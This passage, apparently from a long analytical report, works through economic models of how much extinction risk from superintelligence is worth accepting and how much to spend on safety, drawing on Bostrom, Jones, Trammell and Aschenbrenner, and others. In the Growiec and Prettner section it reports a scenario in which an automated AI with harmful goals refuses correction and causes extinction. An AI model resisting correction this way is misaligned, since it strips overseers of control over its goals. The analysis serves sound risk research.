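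Delaying the medical gains weakens the case less than one might expect. In his IMF slides, Jones warns that AI's effects may take longer than people think, as those of electricity and computers did, and considers 30 years for the full impact. If consumption growth rose at once but the death rate halved only after 30 years, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall by about nine percentage points, to about 20 percent (own calculation). Replacing perpetual youth with death rates that rise with age lowers the cutoff considerably more, and this change to the model's human biology doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. A cutoff near 25 percent requires an AI that stops people's risk of death from rising as they get older, a much larger achievement than curing particular diseases.

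## Bostrom's 2026 model: risk and lifespan for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that everyone who survives the arrival of superintelligence stops ageing and permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Jones's 25 percent figure also depends on AI stopping ageing. Bostrom leaves out consumption and counts only quality-adjusted years of life for people who already exist. On these assumptions, launching an AI with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone would leave average life expectancy unchanged.

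### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he uses the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

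(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1 percent.

The general formula allows for changes in how good life is. With a constant yearly death rate m, a person can expect 1/m more years. If each year has quality q, the expected total is q/m quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, the unit health economists use to compare treatments. Writing 0 for life without superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch, the break-even condition is

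x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

If quality of life stays the same, this is the lifespan part of Jones's cutoff, except that there is no discounting and the death rate falls by a factor of 35 instead of 2.

Bostrom also works out the cutoffs for a gain of only 20 years, in case AI does not solve ageing.

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
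| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom calls the 60-year case very modest, but it would be a huge medical achievement. Adding 20 years to life expectancy would require cutting death rates at every age by more than 80 percent (own arithmetic). Halving death rates would add about eight years, and for that gain his formula would justify a risk of 17 percent.

With Jones's γ of 2, wealth alone can't double the quality of a year of life, because even infinite consumption multiplies the year's utility by only 1.17. Bostrom's quality gains also come from better health, since he expects superintelligence to make old and sick people youthful and healthy again. That would be worth a great deal to an 80-year-old with heart disease and much less to a healthy 25-year-old.

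### Diminishing returns to years of life

A person might not value 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore applies the CRRA formula to years of life:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here x is a person's expected total of remaining QALYs, after any discounting. Bostrom mainly uses a γ of 0.26, with 0.15 and 0.35 as alternatives. These values come from health economists' studies of how people value lives of different lengths, which typically find that utility rises with years of life raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. A γ of 0.26 corresponds to a power of 0.74.

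With that power, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, so the cutoff becomes

1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 = 92.8 percent

The result is 95 percent with γ = 0.15 and 90 percent with γ = 0.35 (own calculation). Curvature of this size therefore hardly changes the answer when nobody discounts the future.

Bostrom's 0.26 applies to lifespan and the γ of 2 in Jones's models applies to consumption, so a person can have both. With that γ, a 35-fold rise in consumption would raise the utility of a year of life by only 16 percent, from 6 to 6.97, which would justify a risk of death of up to 14 percent (own arithmetic). If lifespan rose 35-fold instead, the same person could rationally accept a risk of up to 93 percent.

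At γ = 0.26, utility rises without limit as life gets longer, so without discounting, an endless life would justify any risk short of certain death. Log utility has the same effect in Jones's singularity scenario.

This is partly a result of the formula. Someone who dies at launch has zero years left, and when γ is 1 or more, the CRRA formula gives zero years a utility of minus infinity. A person with this utility function would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of dying at launch, however large the possible gain. Anyone who applies the formula to remaining years must therefore choose a γ below 1, which leaves utility without an upper bound (own derivation). Counting the years a person has already lived avoids this problem. A 33-year-old with 40 years left and γ = 2 over her whole lifespan would accept a risk of up to 44 percent for another 1,400 years, and only 45 percent for an endless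 life (own arithmetic).

As a check, Bostrom tries a bounded formula, u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, with κ (kappa) at about 0.004. Utility then has a ceiling of 250, and 40 undiscounted years are worth about 37. He chooses κ so that the formula has the same curvature as the unbounded one at 65 discounted QALYs, his estimate of the prize when life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3 percent. In that case the bounded formula is slightly less cautious, with a cutoff of 69 percent against 61 for the unbounded one. As with consumption, a ceiling leads to caution only if the prize comes near it. With no discounting and no change in quality, 1,400 years come close to the ceiling, and the bounded formula becomes the stricter of the two, with a cutoff of 85 percent against 93 (own calculation).

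Bostrom prefers the power formula because it usually fits the data better. But the data come from choices about ordinary lifespans, where the two formulas are hard to tell apart. The data therefore provide little evidence about whether a person's ninth century of life would be worth having.

### Discounting puts a ceiling on lifespan

Discounting changes the results far more than curvature does. Bostrom considers annual rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent. These rates represent pure time preference: people care less about a year of life simply because it is further away. The model already includes the chance of dying before that year arrives.

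With a discount rate ρ, a person's expected discounted years are 1/(m + ρ). At 3 percent, the calculation is as follows (own arithmetic):

- Without superintelligence: 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 years
- After a successful launch: 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6 years
- Cutoff: 1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44 percent

At a 3 percent discount rate, even a person who never died would have only 1/0.03, or 33.3, discounted years, less than twice what people already have. Going from 1,400 years to eternity would raise the cutoff by one percentage point, to 45 percent. A discount rate therefore limits the value of extra life, just as a γ above 1 limits the value of extra consumption.

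At a 3 percent discount rate, the debate over how long people could live matters little, since a life expectancy of 200 years would already justify a 36 percent risk (own arithmetic). Bostrom said on The a16z Show that 1,200 to 1,400 years may be a conservative lower bound, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, which also notes that he presents no clinical evidence for such lifespans.

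The next table combines Bostrom's assumptions for a choice between launching now and never launching. The values are this report's own calculations from his formulas, assuming 1,400 years of life after a successful launch.

| Discount rate | No curvature | γ = 0.26 | Life twice as good, no curvature | Life twice as good, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
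| 3% | 44% | 35% | 72% | 61% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% | 66% | 55% |

Adding curvature lowers the cutoff by 3 to 11 percentage points, while raising the discount rate from zero to 3 percent lowers it by 27 to 58. Bostrom's appendices show the same pattern less precisely, because he tests only seven levels of risk. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that assume AI never gets any safer, a person with a 3 percent discount rate accepts a 20 percent risk but refuses 50 percent. If life also becomes twice as good, she accepts 50 percent but refuses 80, with or without curvature. If it becomes ten times as good, she accepts 80 percent.

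The quality weight in this calculation can also include wealth. With γ = 2 over consumption, a singularity would raise the cutoff from 44 percent to 52 percent (own arithmetic). Longer life still accounts for most of the acceptable risk.

It isn't obvious that people should discount their own lives at 3 percent. At that rate, a year of life a century from now is worth a twentieth of this year, and a person's 500th year is worth almost nothing. Someone who thinks her later years would matter as much to her when they came as this year does now should use a rate near zero, which puts her near the top of the table.

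### Real deaths come later

The formula 1/(m + ρ) relies on a constant death rate both before and after superintelligence. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but the wrong timing, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Applied to about 8 billion people, the rate implies 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the population (own arithmetic).

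This does not affect the 97 percent, which depends only on averages, but it matters when people discount future years. At a 3 percent discount rate, someone certain to live 40 more years has 23.3 discounted years to lose instead of 18.2, which lowers her cutoff from 44 to 28 percent. The population average changes less because some people have very few years left. If remaining years were spread evenly between 0 and 80, the cutoff would be about 36 percent (own calculation).

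When safety research can lower the risk over time, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is months or a few years, and that much longer delays are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system.

The high death rate in these results makes waiting look worse than it is. If research cut the risk by 10 percent a year and nobody discounted the future, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula would be when the risk had fallen to 19 percent. With the actual death rate of 0.8 percent, it would be when the risk had fallen to about 6 percent (own calculation).

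### Old and young

People with less to lose would accept more risk. At a 3 percent discount rate, a person with an average of 10 years left would accept a 76 percent risk, compared with 34 percent for a person with 60 years left (own arithmetic, using Bostrom's formula). Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy should generally want superintelligence sooner. A prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to the worst off, would therefore favour an earlier launch.

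Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. If true, it would remove most of the value of a longer life and make an early launch mainly a danger to the young. He rejects the view, arguing that old age looks unappealing today because of illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which superintelligence could reverse. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value being alive, but weaker evidence that they would value living for centuries, because the patients' choices involved only months.

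### The dispute over the 97 percent

Some readers took the break-even figure as a recommendation. According to *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the paper's logic would justify superintelligence even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. That describes the simple model correctly but leaves out everything Bostrom adds to it, including discounting, diminishing returns and differences between people. In a reply to readers, Bostrom said the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk, and that calling the risk acceptable would be misleading. He also warns in the working paper that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

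A more basic objection is that the model leaves out future generations. In a Wired interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom told Steven Levy that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies anyway. Levy answered that after an extinction no more people would be born. Bostrom replied that he had long been concerned about that, but that this paper is about what would be best for people now alive.

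This is a *person-affecting* view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom contrasts it with an impersonal view that also counts everyone who might live later. He notes that his 2003 work used the impersonal view to show that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. In a note at the top of the online version, he explains that he had planned to cover both views but left the impersonal one for later.

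The cutoff falls if people also value humanity's survival. If each living person, or a planner acting for them, values it as much as G extra years of their own life, the cutoff becomes the number of years gained divided by the sum of G and the years after a launch (own derivation). If G is 40, meaning that humanity's survival matters as much to a person as the rest of their own life, the undiscounted cutoff falls only from 97 to 94 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the same assumption makes G 18.2 and lowers the cutoff from 44 to 28 percent.

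Counting future people fully has a much larger effect. If a population of today's size would otherwise last another 12,200 years, the cutoff without discounting is 10 percent (own arithmetic). Bostrom's result therefore holds if future people get moderate weight, but not if they count fully, the view he used to defend.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper on this and several other points. He finds its focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, and objects that even for them it measures well-being instead of what they want. Many people care about future generations, which the model leaves out.

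Bostrom argues that the effects of care for others on the preferred launch date roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. That may be true of relatives who are alive now, but no such balance exists for people who want to have children in the future or who want humanity to continue.

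Häggström also guesses that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people often say they would refuse small risks that they accept in practice, for example by driving. Still, the guess points to a real gap between life-expectancy calculations and people's preferences. With γ = 0.26, the model predicts that a person with 40 years left would accept an even chance of immediate death in return for a little over 100 more years of life (own arithmetic). Anyone who would turn that down is more cautious than Bostrom's main case assumes.

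His angriest charge is that the paper sets up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. Bostrom could disown the policy implications by saying that he only worked out what one moral view entails. He has told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and that it may be one component of a more complex view. Working out the consequences of a single view is normal in philosophy, and the paper's subtitle states the restriction. But some of its conclusions omit the restriction, including the claim that developing superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal illness and unlike Russian roulette. Surgery differs because the patient has agreed to the operation, and other people survive if the patient dies.

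The model also allows only two outcomes, extinction or a good long life. Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive, so no future can be worse than death. If people also had a chance s of living 1,400 years in conditions as bad as ordinary life is good, the break-even condition would become x + 2s < 97 percent (own derivation), so each percentage point of that risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk.

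Häggström thinks that builders of superintelligence should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but that they shouldn't need unanimous consent, since requiring it would amount to a ban. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but his model can be used to estimate what risk a majority might accept if people cared only about their own remaining years. Older people would tolerate more risk than younger ones, so the person of median age, a little over 30, would cast the deciding vote. If she had about 40 fairly certain years left and discounted them at 3 percent, she would vote for a launch only if the risk were below about 28 percent. She would accept even less risk if she wanted children.

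## Models in which society can pay for safety and standing still is also risky

In Jones's first two AI models, the danger is fixed and going without AI is safe. But societies can pay to make a technology safer, and a society that stops developing still faces risk from the dangerous technologies it already has.

### What removing a 1 percent risk is worth

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should spend to reduce the risk that it kills them. He values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 a person. If the danger came within the next two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. This is an upper limit, because $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and safety spending might remove only part of it.

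The calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations. Jones supports it with a comparison to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP. In an earlier study, he, Hall and Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and found that avoiding the pandemic was worth 28 percent of GDP. He concedes that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

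The model behind these figures has one person, who divides income between consumption c and safety spending x for a period of T years. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of life, worth V. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar of consumption adds as much utility as the last dollar of safety, which gives

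s/(1−s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, and η is the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending. For a cautious first estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01, the risk at 1 percent and the value of life at 180 years of consumption. The product of these three numbers is 1.8 percent.

For the full calculation he needs to know how the risk responds to money, and he assumes

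δ(x) = (1−φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·e^(−αx)

Jones sets δ₀, the risk without any spending, at 1 percent. He assumes that unlimited spending could remove a fraction φ = 1/2 of this risk, and he chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger arrives after ten years, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so he lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption.

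The table gives some of his results, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best safety spending, share of GDP each year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
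| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Nobody knows these inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Average spending was 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was low and spending would do little to reduce it.

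### A problem with the units

These percentages are too high for the value of life that the model uses. In the baseline, society spends 15.8 percent of GDP in each of ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, and cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, that cut is worth about 0.4 years of consumption (own arithmetic), roughly a quarter of what society spends on it.

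The cause appears to be that the March 2025 version counts only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If all ten years count, the best spending at a 1 percent risk is zero. Each ten-year result in the table then applies to a risk ten times as high, so a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent. In the simulations, spending would be justified in only about one run in six, or in about half of them if the risk could be as high as 10 percent (own estimates).

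The correction matters less to someone who accepts the expert surveys. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found a median estimate of the risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A reader who accepts those numbers and expects the danger within a decade would arrive at spending as large as Jones reports. If the risk is 1 percent, Jones's simple calculation still shows that removing it would be worth a great deal, but spending on safety would have to be more effective than he assumes.

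### Why γ hardly matters for safety spending

Jones sets γ at 2 throughout. In his baseline, optimal safety spending would be about 18 percent of GDP with γ = 1 and about 14 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation), compared with 15.8 percent with γ = 2. In the one-time gamble, raising γ from 1 to 3 lowered the acceptable risk for a singularity from 100 percent to 2.6 percent.

Safety spending gives up a little of today's consumption for a better chance of staying alive, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) already measures that trade-off. The curvature of utility determines only how quickly the loss of utility grows as society gives up more consumption. In the gamble, the planner also had to value consumption higher than any society has had.

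Expected riches make survival more valuable, though a ceiling on utility limits this effect a little. With γ = 2, optimal safety spending would rise only from 15.8 to about 18 percent even if everyone who survived the decade became infinitely rich. With log utility, a tenfold rise in consumption would be enough to raise it from 18 to about 23 percent (own calculation). So the planner with log utility, who accepts the largest risks for growth, also spends the most on safety once AI is certain to arrive.

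### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Jones's discussant doubted that a country's spending on ordinary safety shows what it would pay to prevent extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked instead at asteroid defence, where the United States already pays to prevent a global catastrophe.

She puts the chance of an asteroid strike that would devastate the United States at 2.4 in a million per year. By a generous count, the American programme cost $3 billion, and she guesses that it halved the risk. Over ten years, halving the risk saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's model values a life at $7.5 million. European spending per person is about half the American level, and other countries spend almost nothing.

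Chevalier offers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Each country also has an incentive to let others pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. She expects this last problem to be worse for AI, since countries that want its economic benefits might take more risk while others pay for safety.

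Her figure is rough because she assumes constant returns to spending and counts only ten years of protection, even though she supposes the reduction in risk is permanent. Counting more years would make the implied value of a life even lower. She accepts that Jones may be right about what society *should* spend if extinction is as bad as the sum of individual deaths. Her evidence is about what governments will actually do, which matters for any model that relies on rich societies choosing safety.

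### Why a halt can be dangerous

In all of Jones's AI models, the danger comes from new technology. Aschenbrenner (2020) allowed it to come from existing technology as well. In his model, researchers can work on consumption or on safety, and the annual risk rises with total consumption and falls as society produces more safety goods. With moderate parameters, the risk rises and later declines. He called the dangerous period a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

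*Life and Growth* had a similar choice between consumption and safety, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth in Jones's fuller model is merely less valuable than safety, while in Aschenbrenner's model a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year. Faster growth can still be the safer choice in Aschenbrenner's model because it shortens the dangerous period.

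Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced that model with a simpler one. The formulas and figures below come from their December 2024 version. Their model starts from the hazard rate, the annual risk that human activity causes extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. If the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, a society that stops advancing its technology keeps its present hazard rate forever. At 0.1 percent a year, it has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and no chance of surviving indefinitely (own arithmetic). Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help either, because the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

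The total risk is the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all the levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it lowers the total whenever the total is finite. If advanced technology never becomes safe, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress.

This argument gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safe. Bounded utility supplies one.

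### How richer societies buy their way out

Let A be the most that people could consume at the current level of technology. A planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic monitoring. Consumption and the hazard rate are then

C = A·x

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

The hazard rate rises with better technology if x stays the same, because α is positive, and falls when x is lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than α, so a society can use its extra output to become safer without consuming less. Utility is CRRA, and technology grows at a constant rate g.

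Let W be the expected value of humanity's whole future. Once the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, the best choice of x satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × W

The left side is the utility gained from a proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the loss from the extra risk it brings. In a poor society the left side is larger even at x = 1, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so eventually it is worth giving up some consumption for safety.

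What happens next depends on γ.

| γ | Value of the future, W | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | grows exponentially | settles at a constant level | zero |
| 1 | grows in a straight line | falls in proportion to 1/time | zero |
| Above 1 | levels off | falls exponentially | positive |

With log utility, the hazard rate rises and then falls like 1/time. This is too slow to avoid eventual catastrophe, because 1/time adds up to an infinite total over an endless future. The hazard rate falls fast enough for the total risk to be finite only when γ is above 1, which is exactly when utility is bounded.

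Consumption still grows in that case, but more slowly than technology allows. The table below shows the long-run rates I calculated from their formulas, assuming α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2 percent a year.

| γ | Yearly growth in consumption | Yearly fall in the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1% |

### One path through the dangerous period

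Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 2 percent and the same values for α, β and g. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is roughly the present. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year, and a year of life is worth four years of consumption.

The hazard rate peaks around year 100, at just under 0.2 percent, and then declines for centuries. The chance that humanity survives from today onwards is about 65 percent.

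Now suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years today. The hazard rate immediately rises from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent a year, so people living through the jump would see the world become more dangerous. But society skips ten years of the dangerous period, and those ten years carried a total risk of

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt, from 0 to 10 = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) = 0.011

A decade of progress therefore raises the chance of survival by only 1.1 percent, from 65 to about 65.7 percent. A policy that cut the hazard rate by a tenth at every date would raise it by almost three percentage points (own arithmetic).

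In this simulation, nobody gives up any consumption for safety until the hazard rate peaks, about 25 years from now. The authors recognise that this is unappealing and attribute it to the shape of their hazard function. If the first dollars of safety spending were extremely effective, the planner would start spending at once, and the long-run results would be the same. The simulated risk over the next decade is about 1 percent, the same as in Jones's baseline, where the planner also spends nothing on safety once the model counts all ten years of lost consumption.

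### What this does to the lesson of bounded utility

In Jones's gambles, a planner with γ above 1 turns down AI because more consumption adds little to a life that is already good. In models where society can pay for safety, the same flat utility curve means that a rich society loses little by giving up consumption to do so. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. A planner with log utility, who would accept almost any risk for a singularity, keeps spending too much on consumption and too little on safety, so extinction is eventually certain.

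The two models imply different growth policies because they assume different sources of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that Jones's set-up, without any safety policy, is a special case of a more general model. In that case, as in the roulette model, a society that stops growing is safe, and a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops. They find that stopping forever is optimal only under that exact combination of assumptions.

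Even a small background risk can noticeably raise the cutoffs for Jones's one-time gamble. Suppose γ is 2 and a world without AI faces a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes. If AI would remove that risk, the largest acceptable risk from the gamble rises from 7.1 to 11.7 percent for a singularity, and from 4.9 to 9.6 percent for 10 percent growth. If AI would leave the other dangers in place, the cutoffs hardly change (own calculation). The danger of standing still is therefore a reason to gamble on AI only if AI would reduce the other dangers.

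In their latest abstract, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Above it, faster growth makes people richer but less safe, which is Jones's dilemma. So even if 2 percent growth is safer than none, 10 percent may not be safer than 2 percent.

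### When faster growth does not help

The result is least secure when the danger comes from developing new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this case with a hazard rate that depends on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, two risky experiments are equally dangerous whether scientists run them at the same time or one after the other, but if ζ is above 1, running them at the same time is more dangerous.

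Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers the total risk only if ζ is below 1. If the planner is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers it as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1)

With β = 2, the limit is 5 for γ = 1.5, 3 for γ = 2 and 2 for γ = 3 (own arithmetic). Stronger curvature therefore makes acceleration *less* likely to be safe here, because the planner responds to a burst of dangerous research with only a little more safety when each further cut in consumption lowers utility a lot.

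The more generous limit also assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. This is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. That limit applies only after society has started paying for safety, which hasn't happened yet in the simulation, so the relevant limit today would be 1. According to a passage from the latest version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be finite with this kind of danger, but it is above zero whenever existing technology carries any risk.

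The argument also assumes that safety speeds up along with all other technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the risk from a given level of technology falls as 1/(1+t)², however fast technology grows. If dangerous technology grows like the square root of time, the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows like time to the power 1.5, the chance is zero (own arithmetic from their formula). An advance in AI that sped up other technology but not safety research would look more like this example than like a ten-year jump in all technology.

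Slowing one technology while safety research continues can therefore lower the risk even if a general slowdown would raise it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models later but at the original pace. Computing power grows fourfold a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and put the rest into safety. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under such a plan, even if safety research is only just productive enough to meet the plan's limits on risk and delay. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. The numbers come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.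 Gan agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that a slowdown without extra safety research only lengthens the time spent at each dangerous level.

Readers raised similar doubts when Aschenbrenner posted a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* on the EA Forum (leopold, 2019). One commenter objected that fear of rivals drives dangerous spending however rich a society is. Another asked why the curves span centuries when people discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. In a later thread, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, commenters doubted that speeding up growth would help if humanity is still far from the peak of risk, or if that peak is very high.

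Within the model, the position and height of the peak don't matter, because skipping any stretch of the curve removes the risk in that stretch. The worry about rivals is more serious, because the model has a single planner who chooses the best policy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms instead. In that model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how much the firms already have.

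Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or even reverse their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest how severe it might be. If society paid for safety as though the future were worth a tenth of its true value, the hazard rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example would peak about 80 years later and about five times as high. The chance of survival would fall from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent (own estimate). A general acceleration would still help slightly, but getting governments to value safety properly would help far more.

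The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people mostly assert the idea of a time of perils without much defence, and he directed part of this criticism at the model in an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. They reply that their current model is robust to it because risk now declines as a result of people's growing willingness to pay for safety. This answers the charge of assertion, but the decline still requires safety to stay affordable, which the model ensures by assuming that β is greater than α. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version allowed for the opposite. If risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research runs into diminishing returns quickly, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

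Slow growth can also make extinction certain. If technology improves only as a power of time, such as t⁴, then with γ = 1.5 and the other values from the simulation, the hazard rate falls too slowly to prevent it. By my own arithmetic from the paper's condition, the power would have to be above 5 for survival to be possible, or above 3 if γ is 2.

### When AI makes the decisions

The economists Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people may lose the chance to buy safety at all. They claim that growth of 20 to 30 percent a year requires full automation, including of high-level decisions, because slow human judgement would otherwise hold the economy back. Extinction can then follow in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or its initially good goals may later turn out to be harmful and it may refuse to let anyone correct them.

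Growiec and Prettner expect the AI to invest in safety as the economy grows if it can be corrected, as in Aschenbrenner's model. If its goals are fixed before anyone notices that growth is raising the risk, nobody pays for safety and extinction is eventually certain, however rich people become.

They then calculate how much risk a planner should accept, using CRRA utility with γ between 0.7 and 2. They prefer values above 1. The economy grows at 1.75 percent without an AI takeover. The next table shows the largest chance of immediate extinction the planner should accept in exchange for 30 percent growth, with a discount rate of 3 percent. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

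| γ | Acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Value of a year of life in their set-up, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Their text gives the limit for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent, but the 0.0028 in their table is a fraction, so the limit is 0.28 percent.

The tiny numbers come mostly from how Growiec and Prettner set the level of utility. They set it to zero when consumption is just enough to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. This puts utility so close to its ceiling that even enormous growth adds almost nothing. With γ = 2, their assumptions imply a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $100 billion for an average American, ten thousand times the figure government agencies use.

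The same normalisation affects their results for a later catastrophe. With γ = 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30 percent growth only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the minimum is about 63 years (own calculation). Their table gives 42 years for log utility.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, and that if the risk can't be reduced to zero, it may be better not to build such an AI. The second conclusion is too strong for γ = 2 with a realistic value of life, because the planner would then accept a risk of up to 8 percent. But they also report that the heads of leading AI companies have put the risk at about 10 to 25 percent, which this planner would still refuse.

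## How large risk aversion is, and whether the formula holds for very rich societies

When growth is the only benefit counted, Jones's planner accepts a 31 percent chance of extinction in exchange for a singularity if γ is 1.26, and a 7 percent chance if γ is 2. Economists have published estimates of γ close to both values, as well as some far below 1 and some above 30. Much of the spread arises because they infer γ from very different kinds of choice.

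### Working hours and happiness

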